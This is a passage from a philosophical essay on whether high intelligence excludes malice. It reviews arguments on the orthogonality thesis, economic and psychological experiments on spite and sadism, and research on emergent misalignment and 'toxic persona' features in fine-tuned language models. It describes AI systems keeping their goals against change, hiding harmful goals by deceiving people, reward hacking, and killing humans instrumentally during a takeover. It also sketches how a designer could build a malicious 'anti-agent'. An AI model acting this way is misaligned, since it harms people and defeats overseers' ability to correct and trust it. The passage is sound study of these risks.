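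Perfect foresight is prediction without errors, so it belongs entirely on the intelligence axis of the graph. If the thesis is true, an agent could have perfect foresight and still lack any moral insight that would exclude malice. Someone who uses "rational" in the substantive sense can accept this and say that the agent at the switch foresees everything and plans perfectly but is not fully rational. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal deserves pursuit and "intelligence" for the ability to pursue it. These terms are useful, but a critic will ask whether a being could have a great deal of one without the other.

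People often act on their moral beliefs, but an agent can predict what they will do without sharing those beliefs. This answers a possible objection, that foresight brings moral insight with it. An agent at a railway station could hardly foresee that the guard would come running if it did not know that he thinks it wrong to ignore a scream, but it does not have to think so itself. Similarly, a fishmonger can predict that his Catholic customers will buy more fish in Lent without being a Catholic.

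### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly, but Stuart Armstrong argues for it at length in *General purpose intelligence* and tries to shift the burden of proof to people who deny it. He admits that the thesis is literally false, because of goals such as wanting to be an idiot. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is not hopelessly complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

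Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent. It works for any goal that someone can express as a score for outcomes, but no real computer could run it. He then imagines giving an agent like this unlimited resources and the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds it.

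Suppose someone thinks that no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of causing strangers pain. On Armstrong's account, this person must also believe that:

- No efficient system with this goal could exist in the real world.
- If a being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources had this goal and tried to build such a system, it would fail.
- A human society that was determined to build one would also fail, even if it had a million years and vast resources.
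- A rich society that was itself determined to cause strangers pain could not do so efficiently.
- No training by rewards, and no evolutionary pressure, could produce a highly efficient system with this goal.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He acknowledges that the later ones all follow from the first, so they are not independent difficulties. Someone who thought he had roughly the kind of proof Kornai hoped for would not be troubled by them, since a million years would not help a society to do the impossible. But the claim about a cruel society looks false. Armstrong mentions the crowds who enjoyed public torture and executions, and plenty of societies have organised cruelty efficiently, although the officials often had further purposes, such as frightening rebels. Someone who denies the thesis would do better to argue that malice becomes impossible only at much higher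 levels of intelligence.

Armstrong also thinks it very unlikely that greater intelligence pushes every system towards the same moral goal. If it did, a malicious designer who knew about this effect and did everything possible to prevent it would have to fail every time. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry. But chess computers only process chess, and critics of the thesis are mostly concerned with systems that understand people.

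Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the goals of one particular agent. If *U* measures how well the victim's projects are going, the anti-agent tries to maximise −*U*. Suppose three ways of spending an afternoon would leave *U* at 10, 4 or 0. A devoted servant would choose the first and the anti-agent the last. Both need the same forecasts and the same skill at planning, and their goals differ only by a minus sign. Armstrong imagines an anti-agent that carries on even after its victim has died, despoiling the victim's country because the victim would not have wanted it to.

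This is very nearly malice by design. Most people want things that are good for them, so the anti-agent would nearly always hurt its victim. An exception would be a victim who wanted to drink himself to death, whom the anti-agent would help by keeping him from alcohol. A designer could remove such exceptions by making *U* measure the victim's well-being instead.

Adding a minus sign is easy only if a system stores its goal separately from the rest of its machinery. Armstrong knows that people and neural networks do not work like this, so he suggests a different method for them. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and he does not become any less intelligent. A designer could build the same arrangement into one machine, with a fairly simple part that checks how the work is going and punishes the rest if it goes badly. The threatened part would at first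 cause harm only to avoid punishment. But the machine as a whole would pursue harm as its goal, and Armstrong thinks the threatened part would soon adopt that goal as its own if it were anything like a human being.

### Why a cruel agent would stay cruel

A malicious agent may stay malicious as it learns more. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to keep their final goals, because they are more likely to achieve those goals if they still want to achieve them later. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains how this works. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips wonders whether it would be better to protect ecosystems. To decide, it needs a standard for "better", and its current standard is the number of paperclips. It would make fewer of them if it changed its goal, so it keeps the goal.

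Suppose someone offers the agent at the switch a pill that would make it kind. The agent refuses because it foresees that it would spend the next ten years helping strangers, which is terrible by its present standards. A less far-sighted sadist might have taken the pill out of curiosity. A kind agent would also refuse a pill that would make it cruel, so the argument supports keeping whatever goal an agent already has.

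There are exceptions. Bostrom points out that if other agents can see what an agent wants, it may benefit from making promise-keeping one of its final goals, much as Gauthier's constrained maximisers benefit from being visibly trustworthy. An agent might also have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. People sometimes choose to change their values, as when a man who is not fond of children decides to have a child he expects to love.

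Häggström imagines a stronger AI capturing the paperclip machine. The captor offers to maintain a pile of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. Otherwise, the captor threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip the captor finds. The machine agrees because this gets it the most paperclips. A sadist could similarly give up its malice if someone guaranteed enough suffering in return, without having learned that malice was wrong.

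### Could it really never ask whether its goal was worth having?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think people who worry about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When they warn that a superintelligent machine would be beyond human control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they say such a machine could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without examining it. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering which goals matter and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

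Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Some people expect such a machine to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could improve its chances by killing everyone. But these people do not expect it to realise that stabbing people hurts them, which is a reason not to do it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the machine can think beyond the game enough to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, they see no reason why it could not go further and ask whether winning matters.

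Häggström replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, but that being more intelligent would not make it accept them unless they were true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "killing everyone has negative utility" means that the machine would win fewer games by doing so, the claim is false, other things being equal. If it means that killing everyone would break one of the Ten Commandments many times over, the machine can agree without changing its plans, because it does not care about them.

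The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that something else was worthier. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better. This answer comes close to making the thesis true by definition, since we could say that any agent that improved morally had better goals all along. Häggström admits some circularity, because he assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind.

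Müller and Cannon are right that a definition alone cannot show that a generally intelligent agent could keep a cruel goal. But they have not shown that it would give one up. Their evidence is that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. People have many goals, though, and can use some to criticise others. A gambler may stop for the sake of his children, but if he had only ever cared about gambling, he would have had no other goal to stop for. An agent can also examine its goal carefully and approve of it, as the coherent Caligula does.

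### Learning right and wrong along with everything else

Another criticism concerns how an agent becomes intelligent. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's 2020 suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. For example, a girl who learns to tell whether her little brother is hurt or only pretending may be learning both about other minds and about when to help. If AI systems learned this way, it might be hard to remove their moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of their intelligence.

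As Dung says, Railton does not claim that this is the only way to build a superintelligence, so he can accept that a malicious one is possible while thinking it unlikely. Dung also objects that someone can understand morality without caring about it. A machine could give better moral advice than any human, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting nothing but paperclips. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that skill at moral reasoning is enough, but it is less effective against Railton, who is talking about responsiveness. If the girl could see that her brother was hurt but felt no inclination to help, we would not normally say that she was responding to it. We need experiments, rather than a definition of "intelligence", to find out whether the two kinds of learning go together.

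Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from what people have written. Heylighen thinks these values help the models pick out what is relevant. A system without such values would face the frame problem, because the facts that might bear on a decision combine in too many ways for any computer to check.

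Heylighen may be right that intelligence requires a sense of what is relevant. But a burglar and a locksmith notice the same things about a door and use them for different purposes. People have also written a great deal about cruelty, sometimes approvingly, so a model that learns human values from text could learn malice too. Heylighen himself thinks we still have to make sure that language models apply the ethical values they have learned.

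*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes more modestly that language models' moral understanding makes them less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Such a model would be unlikely to paralyse people's faces in a grin if asked to make them smile. But if a system had the goal of hurting people, its moral understanding might only help it hide that goal. The paper notes that bad goals may be difficult to detect, since a system with them would have a reason to deceive us.

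### A machine that has to learn what it wants

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more elaborate argument. He does not rely on Korsgaard's claim that any coherent agent must be moral, because a coherent Caligula seems possible to him. He starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what to do:

1. Nobody can fully specify a complicated goal in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" does not settle whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold any paper.
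2. So a superintelligence with a complicated goal would have to learn what the goal was.
3. Learning requires a standard of success. If this standard were a further goal, that would be the machine's real final goal. It must therefore be something more formal, such as the coherence of everything the machine believes and wants.
4. A coherent agent makes plans that fit with the goals of its future selves. If it is software that can copy and alter itself, there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants.
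5. There is no sharp line between the machine and its predecessors either, and these include the people who designed it. Nor is there a sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's.
6. So the machine would try to make its goals cohere with everybody's, and this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

On this account, the paperclip machine would work out that people want paperclips to hold paper together, and would not turn them into paperclips. Even if its designer were a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, as Petersen imagines, the machine would treat her wish as only one among many.

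The fifth step resembles Nagel's attempt to get from "I am one person among others" to concern for the others, and it has a similar weakness. Two things can be clearly distinct even if there is no sharp boundary between them. The machine could know that its history connects it to the stranger at the station and still give his wishes no weight. It might also learn what people want as a fact about them, rather than as part of working out its own goal, and learning more could then make it a better anti-agent.

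Petersen acknowledges that his argument does not cover goals simple enough to specify in advance. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, which he says is hardly a triumph by philosophical standards.

### If the truth about morality motivates

The last of these objections, which Dung attributes to Häggström, combines moral realism with judgement internalism, much as Swinburne's argument about God did. If there are moral truths that people can know, a superintelligence would know them too. If sincere moral judgements always motivate, the superintelligence would then be motivated to act morally.

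Häggström is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but grants that most of his reasoning about stable goals would fail if it were true. The views it relies on are not rare among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. He does not report how many accepted both, but he thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists.

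Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, on which the motivation can be defeated. Dung grants the strong version but still rejects the conclusion. He points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so we cannot use it to predict what a machine will do. Suppose a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this might happen and say that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, since it had no motivation to avoid it. Similarly, if a chess club counts only people who have paid as members, every member has paid, but the rule does not make anybody pay.

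The reply that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and so would have to judge sincerely, assumes both that intelligence alone is enough for moral knowledge and that everyone who has this knowledge is moved by it. The second assumption makes the first harder to defend, because a superintelligence would then be unable to know the moral truths without being moved by them. Whichever assumption we accept, we still need an explanation of the other.

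*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values regardless of what its designers want. The conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, since a machine that wanted to hurt people might be extremely intelligent without being a genuine moral agent.

### Rewards

Dung also offers some positive evidence for the thesis. Engineers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what the system does and training makes it better at getting high scores. Dung thinks that engineers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward function. The reward function corresponds to a final goal, and skill at maximising it corresponds to intelligence. For example, systems that play video games have sometimes learned to score more by going round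 in circles than by playing as the designers intended, and they do this very competently even though it looks pointless.

If engineers can reward a system for going round in circles, they could presumably also reward it for making people scream. But Dung leaves open whether many different reward functions could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. A video game is a very limited world. If only certain rewards could teach a system to cope with the real world, its intelligence would put some limits on its goals. He is also unsure whether his argument applies to systems that learn in other ways.

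Another assumption of the argument is that a system's final goal is whatever its reward function scores. This seems reasonable on Dung's thin notion of a goal as a pattern in behaviour. But a system that was rewarded for making actors scream might have learned to seek the noise rather than the pain, in which case a recording would satisfy its goal just as well.

### Possible is not the same as likely

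The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine revises it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If objective moral truths compel every intelligent agent, it could come to rest in only one place. The number of possible resting places may also be somewhere in between, in which case the machine's starting point would matter a great deal, but nobody knows whether any of these final goals would be malicious.

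If we knew nothing about an agent's goals, we would have no reason to think malice improbable. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models this kind of ignorance by supposing that the agent's utilities are drawn at random, and that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely result. If we apply this model to two outcomes that differ only in whether a stranger is in pain, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the pain as its absence. However, Tarsney uses the model to study power, not malice, and engineers do not choose goals at random. Most of them are trying to make systems that help people, so to estimate how likely malice is, we would have to look at how well their methods work.

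### Harm without hatred

An AI system free of malice could still be extremely dangerous. Petersen points out that a paperclip maximiser would turn people into paperclips because of what it values, not out of malice. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but has other uses for your atoms. Soares writes that a completely indifferent superintelligence might kill everyone by burning living things for energy, or by enclosing the sun to collect its light, which would leave the Earth to freeze. It might also kill people to prevent them from building a second superintelligence that would compete with it.

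If an AI indifferent to people burned them for fuel or killed them to prevent competition, the harm would be instrumental, and if it froze them by enclosing the sun, the harm would be a side effect. It would achieve its goal just as well if it could get the energy and security without hurting anybody, but it would make no effort to find a harmless way. Bostrom warns that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as this helped it calculate more digits, then turn on them as soon as destroying them would help more.

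Perfect foresight could remove one of these motives. A system that knew nobody would ever build a competitor would not need to kill people as a precaution. But it could still have a reason to burn them for energy, and it would know exactly how much energy it could get.

Philosophers disagree about how far we can predict such behaviour. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he shows that we often cannot tell which option would give an agent the most power unless we know something about what it wants. The prediction is more reliable if the agent has a good chance of getting almost complete power. He mentions two philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, who have been more sceptical.

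In the comments on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that a powerful AI would gain very little by killing everyone, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If the figure is a billionth, an AI that valued human survival even slightly more than that would leave us alone, while an indifferent one would not. An AI with an equally slight dislike of people might kill them even if it lost a billionth of its resources by doing so. One reason Christiano lists for why AI systems might kill us is that they may just not like humans very much. He thinks the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths is more like 50 per cent than 99 per cent. Soares replies that his post is only about an AI that does not care about us at all. He thinks making an AI care about us a little would be almost as hard as giving it good goals in general.

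If Christiano is right about the resources needed to spare humanity, preventing even a little malice in an AI is well worthwhile, and giving it a little kindness would be worth still more. But kindness might not save us if it took the wrong form. Häggström discusses a possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the true morality tells everyone to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed it would rearrange as much matter as it could, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, because human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to maximise pleasure.

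## Do knowledge and intelligence reduce cruelty in people?

Economists can't test an agent with perfect foresight, but they can give ordinary people a choice so simple that they foresee its main result. If someone presses a key, a stranger loses some money and nobody gains any. If malice always rested on a mistake about consequences, people should hardly ever press the key.

### Paying to make other people poorer

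*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment with 116 people, mostly students, at Warwick University. They sat in groups of four and first won or lost money by betting. The experimenters openly gave extra money to the first two members of each group in alphabetical order, which left these two with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy some of the others' winnings. Destroying a pound cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could keep any of what they destroyed. Even so, 62.5 per cent of people paid to do it, and the average participant lost nearly half of their money.

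Confusion about the rules doesn't seem to explain why people destroyed money. They had practised on a screen that showed what each choice would do to everyone's money, and when Zizzo and Oswald left out ten people who still seemed confused, the proportion who destroyed money hardly changed. The price also had little effect on whether people destroyed money, though they destroyed less of it at 25p.

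Their motives were mixed. The poorer players targeted money that others had been given more than money that others had won by betting, which suggests that they cared about fairness. Some of the richer players expected an attack, and one wrote afterwards, "So I fried them first (1000 each!), heh, heh, heh". Someone who only wanted equality would have been equally content if the experimenters had given everybody the same gift, much as Tom the fisherman might have accepted a better boat instead of sinking Rosa's. The experiment shows that people will pay to harm others when they gain no money by it, but not that they want the harm for its own sake.

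*Fear the evil eye* describes a similar experiment. After everyone had decided, the experimenter picked one player at random and carried out only that player's decision, so a player whose decision counted could not lose money to the others. Almost half of the players still paid to destroy money, and they destroyed about 23 per cent of what the others had earned.

### Taking the usual motives away

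Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness as a motive too. They paid 40 undergraduates at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements. Each student had the same anonymous partner throughout, and both could expect to earn the same amount. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings without gaining or losing any money themselves.

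In one version, students could see exactly what their partner had done, and they destroyed their partner's money in 8.5 per cent of their decisions. In the other version, each student also lost a random amount of up to €1.60, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame. Students then destroyed money in 39.4 per cent of their decisions. Those who had earned less were no more destructive than the rest, so envy does not seem to explain the destruction.

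Abbink and Sadrieh think the students enjoyed being nasty, but they admit that some may have wanted to finish ahead of their partners or expected their partners to be nasty to them. Also, only twenty pairs played the game, each repeatedly, so a few vindictive pairs could have greatly affected the averages. If the percentages are roughly right, though, they are good evidence for part of what Hobbes said. Fear of retaliation restrained most of the students who could have been found out, but apparently did not stop them from wanting to do harm.

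Retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because people also behave worse in secret when they play only once. Abbink and Herrmann tested a one-round game in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2009), where destroying a partner's money cost a fifth of the amount destroyed. According to Jeon and Mago's review, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (2026), 25.8 per cent of people destroyed their partner's money when chance might have destroyed it anyway, compared with 10 per cent when it could not. Perhaps people mind what their victims think of them, or find it easier to excuse themselves when the victim might have lost the money anyway.

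### Fear, boredom and better information

More than half of the people who destroyed money in that experiment when the loss could have been due to chance expected their partners to do the same to them. To remove this fear, several experimenters have let only one of the two players do damage. Jeon and Mago report that the results varied widely. When Abbink and de Haan let both players disable each other, 77.8 per cent of the games ended in destruction, but when only one player could strike, nobody did. In an experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, the same change reduced the proportion who struck from about half to 4 per cent. But in two other experiments where the victim could do nothing, 11 and 15.5 per cent of people still destroyed money.

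Perfect foresight would prevent much of the harm that people do out of fear, because an agent that knew its partner was harmless would not need to strike first. Some people may have used their suspicions as an excuse, but the fall from 77.8 per cent to zero suggests that many were really afraid. Socrates would have been right to call this a mistake, at least when their partners had meant to leave them alone.

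The people who struck when they had nothing to fear are more of a problem for him, but even they may not have been malicious. Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer found that people were much less destructive when they had another activity alongside the game. Someone with nothing else to do might destroy a stranger's money just to make something happen. Others may like to influence what happens to people, for better or worse. In a Namibian experiment by Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 16 per cent of those who destroyed another person's money also gave more than the median amount to a common fund.

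*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people reduced somebody else's income in about 30 per cent of the cases where they could do so without any financial gain. It found no sign that journals preferred studies reporting more destruction, and published studies reported somewhat less of it than unpublished ones. However, the average covers very different games. People did harm in 60 per cent of decisions in games that imitate feuds, but in only 14 per cent in games where they could first cooperate and then punish one another. The average also doesn't explain why people destroyed money.

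Better information sometimes makes people less harsh. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Takahashi and Tanaka asked people in Japan about businesses that stayed open after the government asked them to close. Participants were willing to reduce donations to these businesses, even at a cost to themselves. When they learned that a shop was following safety rules or might go bankrupt, they no longer treated it worse than other shops. Spinoza and Nussbaum would both have expected something like this, because the new facts made the participants' grievance look less reasonable.

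### Working for the chance to hurt someone

A better test of whether people want harm for its own sake is how much trouble they will take to cause it. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) used questionnaires to measure how much people enjoy everyday cruelty, then observed their behavior.

In the first study, 71 students chose among four unpleasant jobs: feeding live bugs into a grinder, helping someone else do it, cleaning dirty toilets or putting a hand in iced water. The grinder had a hidden barrier, so no bugs died. According to the British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"*, 53 per cent chose to kill bugs or help with the killing. Students with high sadism scores were more likely to choose killing. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* adds that high scorers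 who chose killing reported more pleasure than those who chose other jobs, and that their enjoyment seemed to rise with the number of bugs they put in the grinder.

In the second study, participants could blast an opponent with loud white noise, although the opponent had done nothing to them and would not retaliate. When this was easy, sadists did it, but so did people with several other unpleasant traits, such as narcissism. Some participants first had to earn the chance by doing a dull task, crossing out letters in a Latin text, and only the sadists were willing to do it.

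Boredom is an unlikely explanation, since crossing out letters in Latin is itself boring. The sadists also understood what the noise would do, because they were working for the chance to inflict it. This is the closest of these experiments to the agent at the switch. But a blast of noise is much milder than torture, and a questionnaire that asks whether people enjoy hurting others may partly measure who is willing to admit it. Sadism also may not be the best name for the trait. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* covers a later experiment, also with bugs and noise, in which psychopathy was the strongest predictor of enjoyment.

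David Chester and his colleagues found that sadistic people got pleasure from aggression when they believed that their victims were suffering, as the University of Kentucky's *Do sadists feel sad after inflicting pain?* describes. Chester even suggests that making sadists less aware of the harm they do might reduce violence. If sadists were cruel because they failed to realise how their victims felt, one would expect the opposite. Pearce would say that the sadists still did not feel the suffering as their victims did, but they would have enjoyed themselves less if they had known less.

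Chester's team also found that sadistic people tended to feel worse after hurting someone. Foresight might therefore deter a sadist who wanted only pleasure, but not one who was willing to feel worse afterwards.

### Knowing that it is wrong

Sadists might lack moral knowledge instead. Psychologists have studied this mostly in psychopaths, people who tend to be callous, manipulative and remorseless. In "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. In such dilemmas, someone can save several lives by harming one person, for example by diverting a runaway trolley or pushing a man into its path. All three groups thought it was worse to do the harm with one's own hands, and the psychopaths' answers followed much the same pattern as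 everyone else's.

These psychopaths may be the amoralists who judgement internalists say don't exist, or they may have learned only what other people call wrong. We can't tell which from their answers. Fourteen people is also a very small group, and a person could answer questions about trolleys normally and still be unusual in other ways.

Most people think that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. In 1995, James Blair reported that imprisoned psychopaths drew this distinction much less clearly than other prisoners. They tended to call every act seriously wrong, whatever the rules, and may just have been trying to make a good impression. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore told 109 offenders in advance that half of the acts on a list were ones that people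 consider wrong even when no rule forbids them. The offenders had to pick out which ones, so condemning everything no longer helped. Their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld likewise found only a small relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

Psychopaths seem to have some trouble learning. Joseph Newman and David Kosson had prisoners learn by trial and error which numbers on a screen would win them money and which would lose it. The psychopaths kept responding to losing numbers more often than the other prisoners did. But when they only had to avoid losses, they learned as well as the others. This gives a little support to Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning have a common basis. However, the psychopaths had a fairly specific difficulty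 noticing penalties while pursuing a reward, and someone with that difficulty could still predict very well how much a victim would suffer.

Psychopaths are better evidence about indifference than about malice. When Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter examined the records of 125 Canadian murderers, they classified about 93 per cent of the psychopaths' killings as primarily instrumental, meaning that they were a means to something else, such as money or sex. The figure for the other murderers was about 48 per cent. Better moral knowledge would not have restrained the psychopaths unless they had cared about it, and many of them would presumably have let their victims live if there had been an easier way to get what they wanted.

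### Clever people and repeated games

Intelligence might make people better behaved even if moral knowledge does not. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in "Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions" (2019). They gave participants a test of abstract reasoning and, without telling them why, sorted them into groups with higher and lower scores. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Tom and Rosa. After each round, a pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another together.

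At first, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. With practice, cooperation became almost universal in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. This fits an earlier survey by Garett Jones, who found that students at American universities with higher average test scores cooperated more in such games.

When Proto and his colleagues made cooperation less profitable by reducing the chance of another round to 50 per cent, the high-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the low-scoring ones. If intelligence had given people kinder aims, the difference should have remained. The more intelligent players seem mainly to have been better at seeing when cooperation was profitable and at sticking to it. In a later study, the same economists found that less intelligent players made more mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

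So the results support the prudential argument only where it was already strongest, among people who will meet again and can hurt each other. They are not evidence that an intelligent player would spare somebody who couldn't retaliate. They also do not show that the less intelligent players were malicious, because a player who betrays his partner gets more money in that round. To test whether intelligence reduces malice, researchers would have to sort people in the same way and then let them destroy a stranger's money for no gain.

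### From students to perfect forecasters

Even that experiment would not settle what an agent with perfect foresight would want. Suppose destruction fell from 30 per cent among people with average scores to 10 per cent among the most intelligent. Among perfect reasoners it might fall to zero, or it might stop at 5 per cent because those few simply wanted others to suffer. Highly intelligent people also tend to differ from others in education and income, so we could not be sure that intelligence caused the fall. And all the participants would be human, with much the same evolved sympathies and resentments, which an agent of another kind might lack.

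A defender of Socrates can always say that the participants still had something to learn. The sadist with the Latin text may never have thought hard about what his opponent was feeling, or may have wrongly expected to feel better afterwards. No experiment with imperfectly informed people can rule this out. But he knew that the noise would be unpleasant, that his opponent had done nothing to him and that he was giving up his own time to inflict it. He had not missed any obvious consequence, so the defender has to say what else he had failed to understand.

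If nobody had ever crossed out a letter, that would have supported Hume's suspicion that human beings are never purely malicious. It would not have proved that malice is impossible, because a creature without fellow-feeling might behave differently.

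## Do capability and good aims go together in trained AI systems?

AI researchers can retrain a system and see whether its abilities and its aims change together, whereas psychologists have to study people more or less as they find them. AI researchers can also build systems that have no evolved sympathies, although these systems learn from text written by people who have them.

### Lessons in bad code

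In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In the most informative control, Betley's group used almost the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Most of the hostility disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). So the flaws alone were not enough to make the model hostile, and the assistant's apparent reason for supplying them also mattered. Similarly, we would judge the character of a chemist who explains poisons to a class differently from that of one who slips the same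 poisons into prescriptions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, a subtly wrong and an absurdly wrong answer. Only the models trained on wrong answers became misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o began its list with freelance work. A version fine-tuned only on bad car advice began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

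None of those suggestions is malicious in the sense of wanting to hurt people for its own sake. A bank robber, for example, wants the money. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes anything illegal or unethical. Their figures therefore include a good deal of instrumental harm and overstate how often the models expressed malice in this narrower sense.

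The training does not seem to have simply broken the models. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. But a model that answers coherently may still have lost subtler abilities. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes to test this by giving a model harmful training while preserving the way it answers questionnaires in the voices of various characters. If its usual assistant character still became misaligned, the change would not depend on that kind of damage.

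Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect as bad examples. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by scoring its own answers and giving wrong ones higher scores. The model became more misaligned as training went on. A score contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so they suspect that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

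### The villain in the library

To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, or "features". Some features correspond to things people can recognise, such as sarcasm. The researchers picked the 1,000 features, from about 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most during the harmful training, then artificially strengthened each one to see what the model would do.

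The most influential feature responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the misalignment. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm. The written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models even included references to playing a part, such as a "bad boy".

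Later work suggests that harmful training draws on a persona the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that harmful training in four unrelated subjects used the same small group of internal directions, which existed before the training began. In one test, 27.7 per cent of answers were misaligned after ordinary harmful training, but none were when the researchers removed these directions throughout the training. When they added the directions to a model with no harmful training, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

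In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did something similar with four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for the kind of text the features came from and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

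This could explain why training a model to write bad code changes so much of its other behaviour. In a novel, a butler who waters down the medicine is unlikely to be kind to the children. Similarly, a model that learns to supply bad code, as if on purpose, may be learning what sort of character it is supposed to be and taking on that character's other traits. Alternatively, the adjustments that make the model write bad code may just happen to affect its other behaviour.

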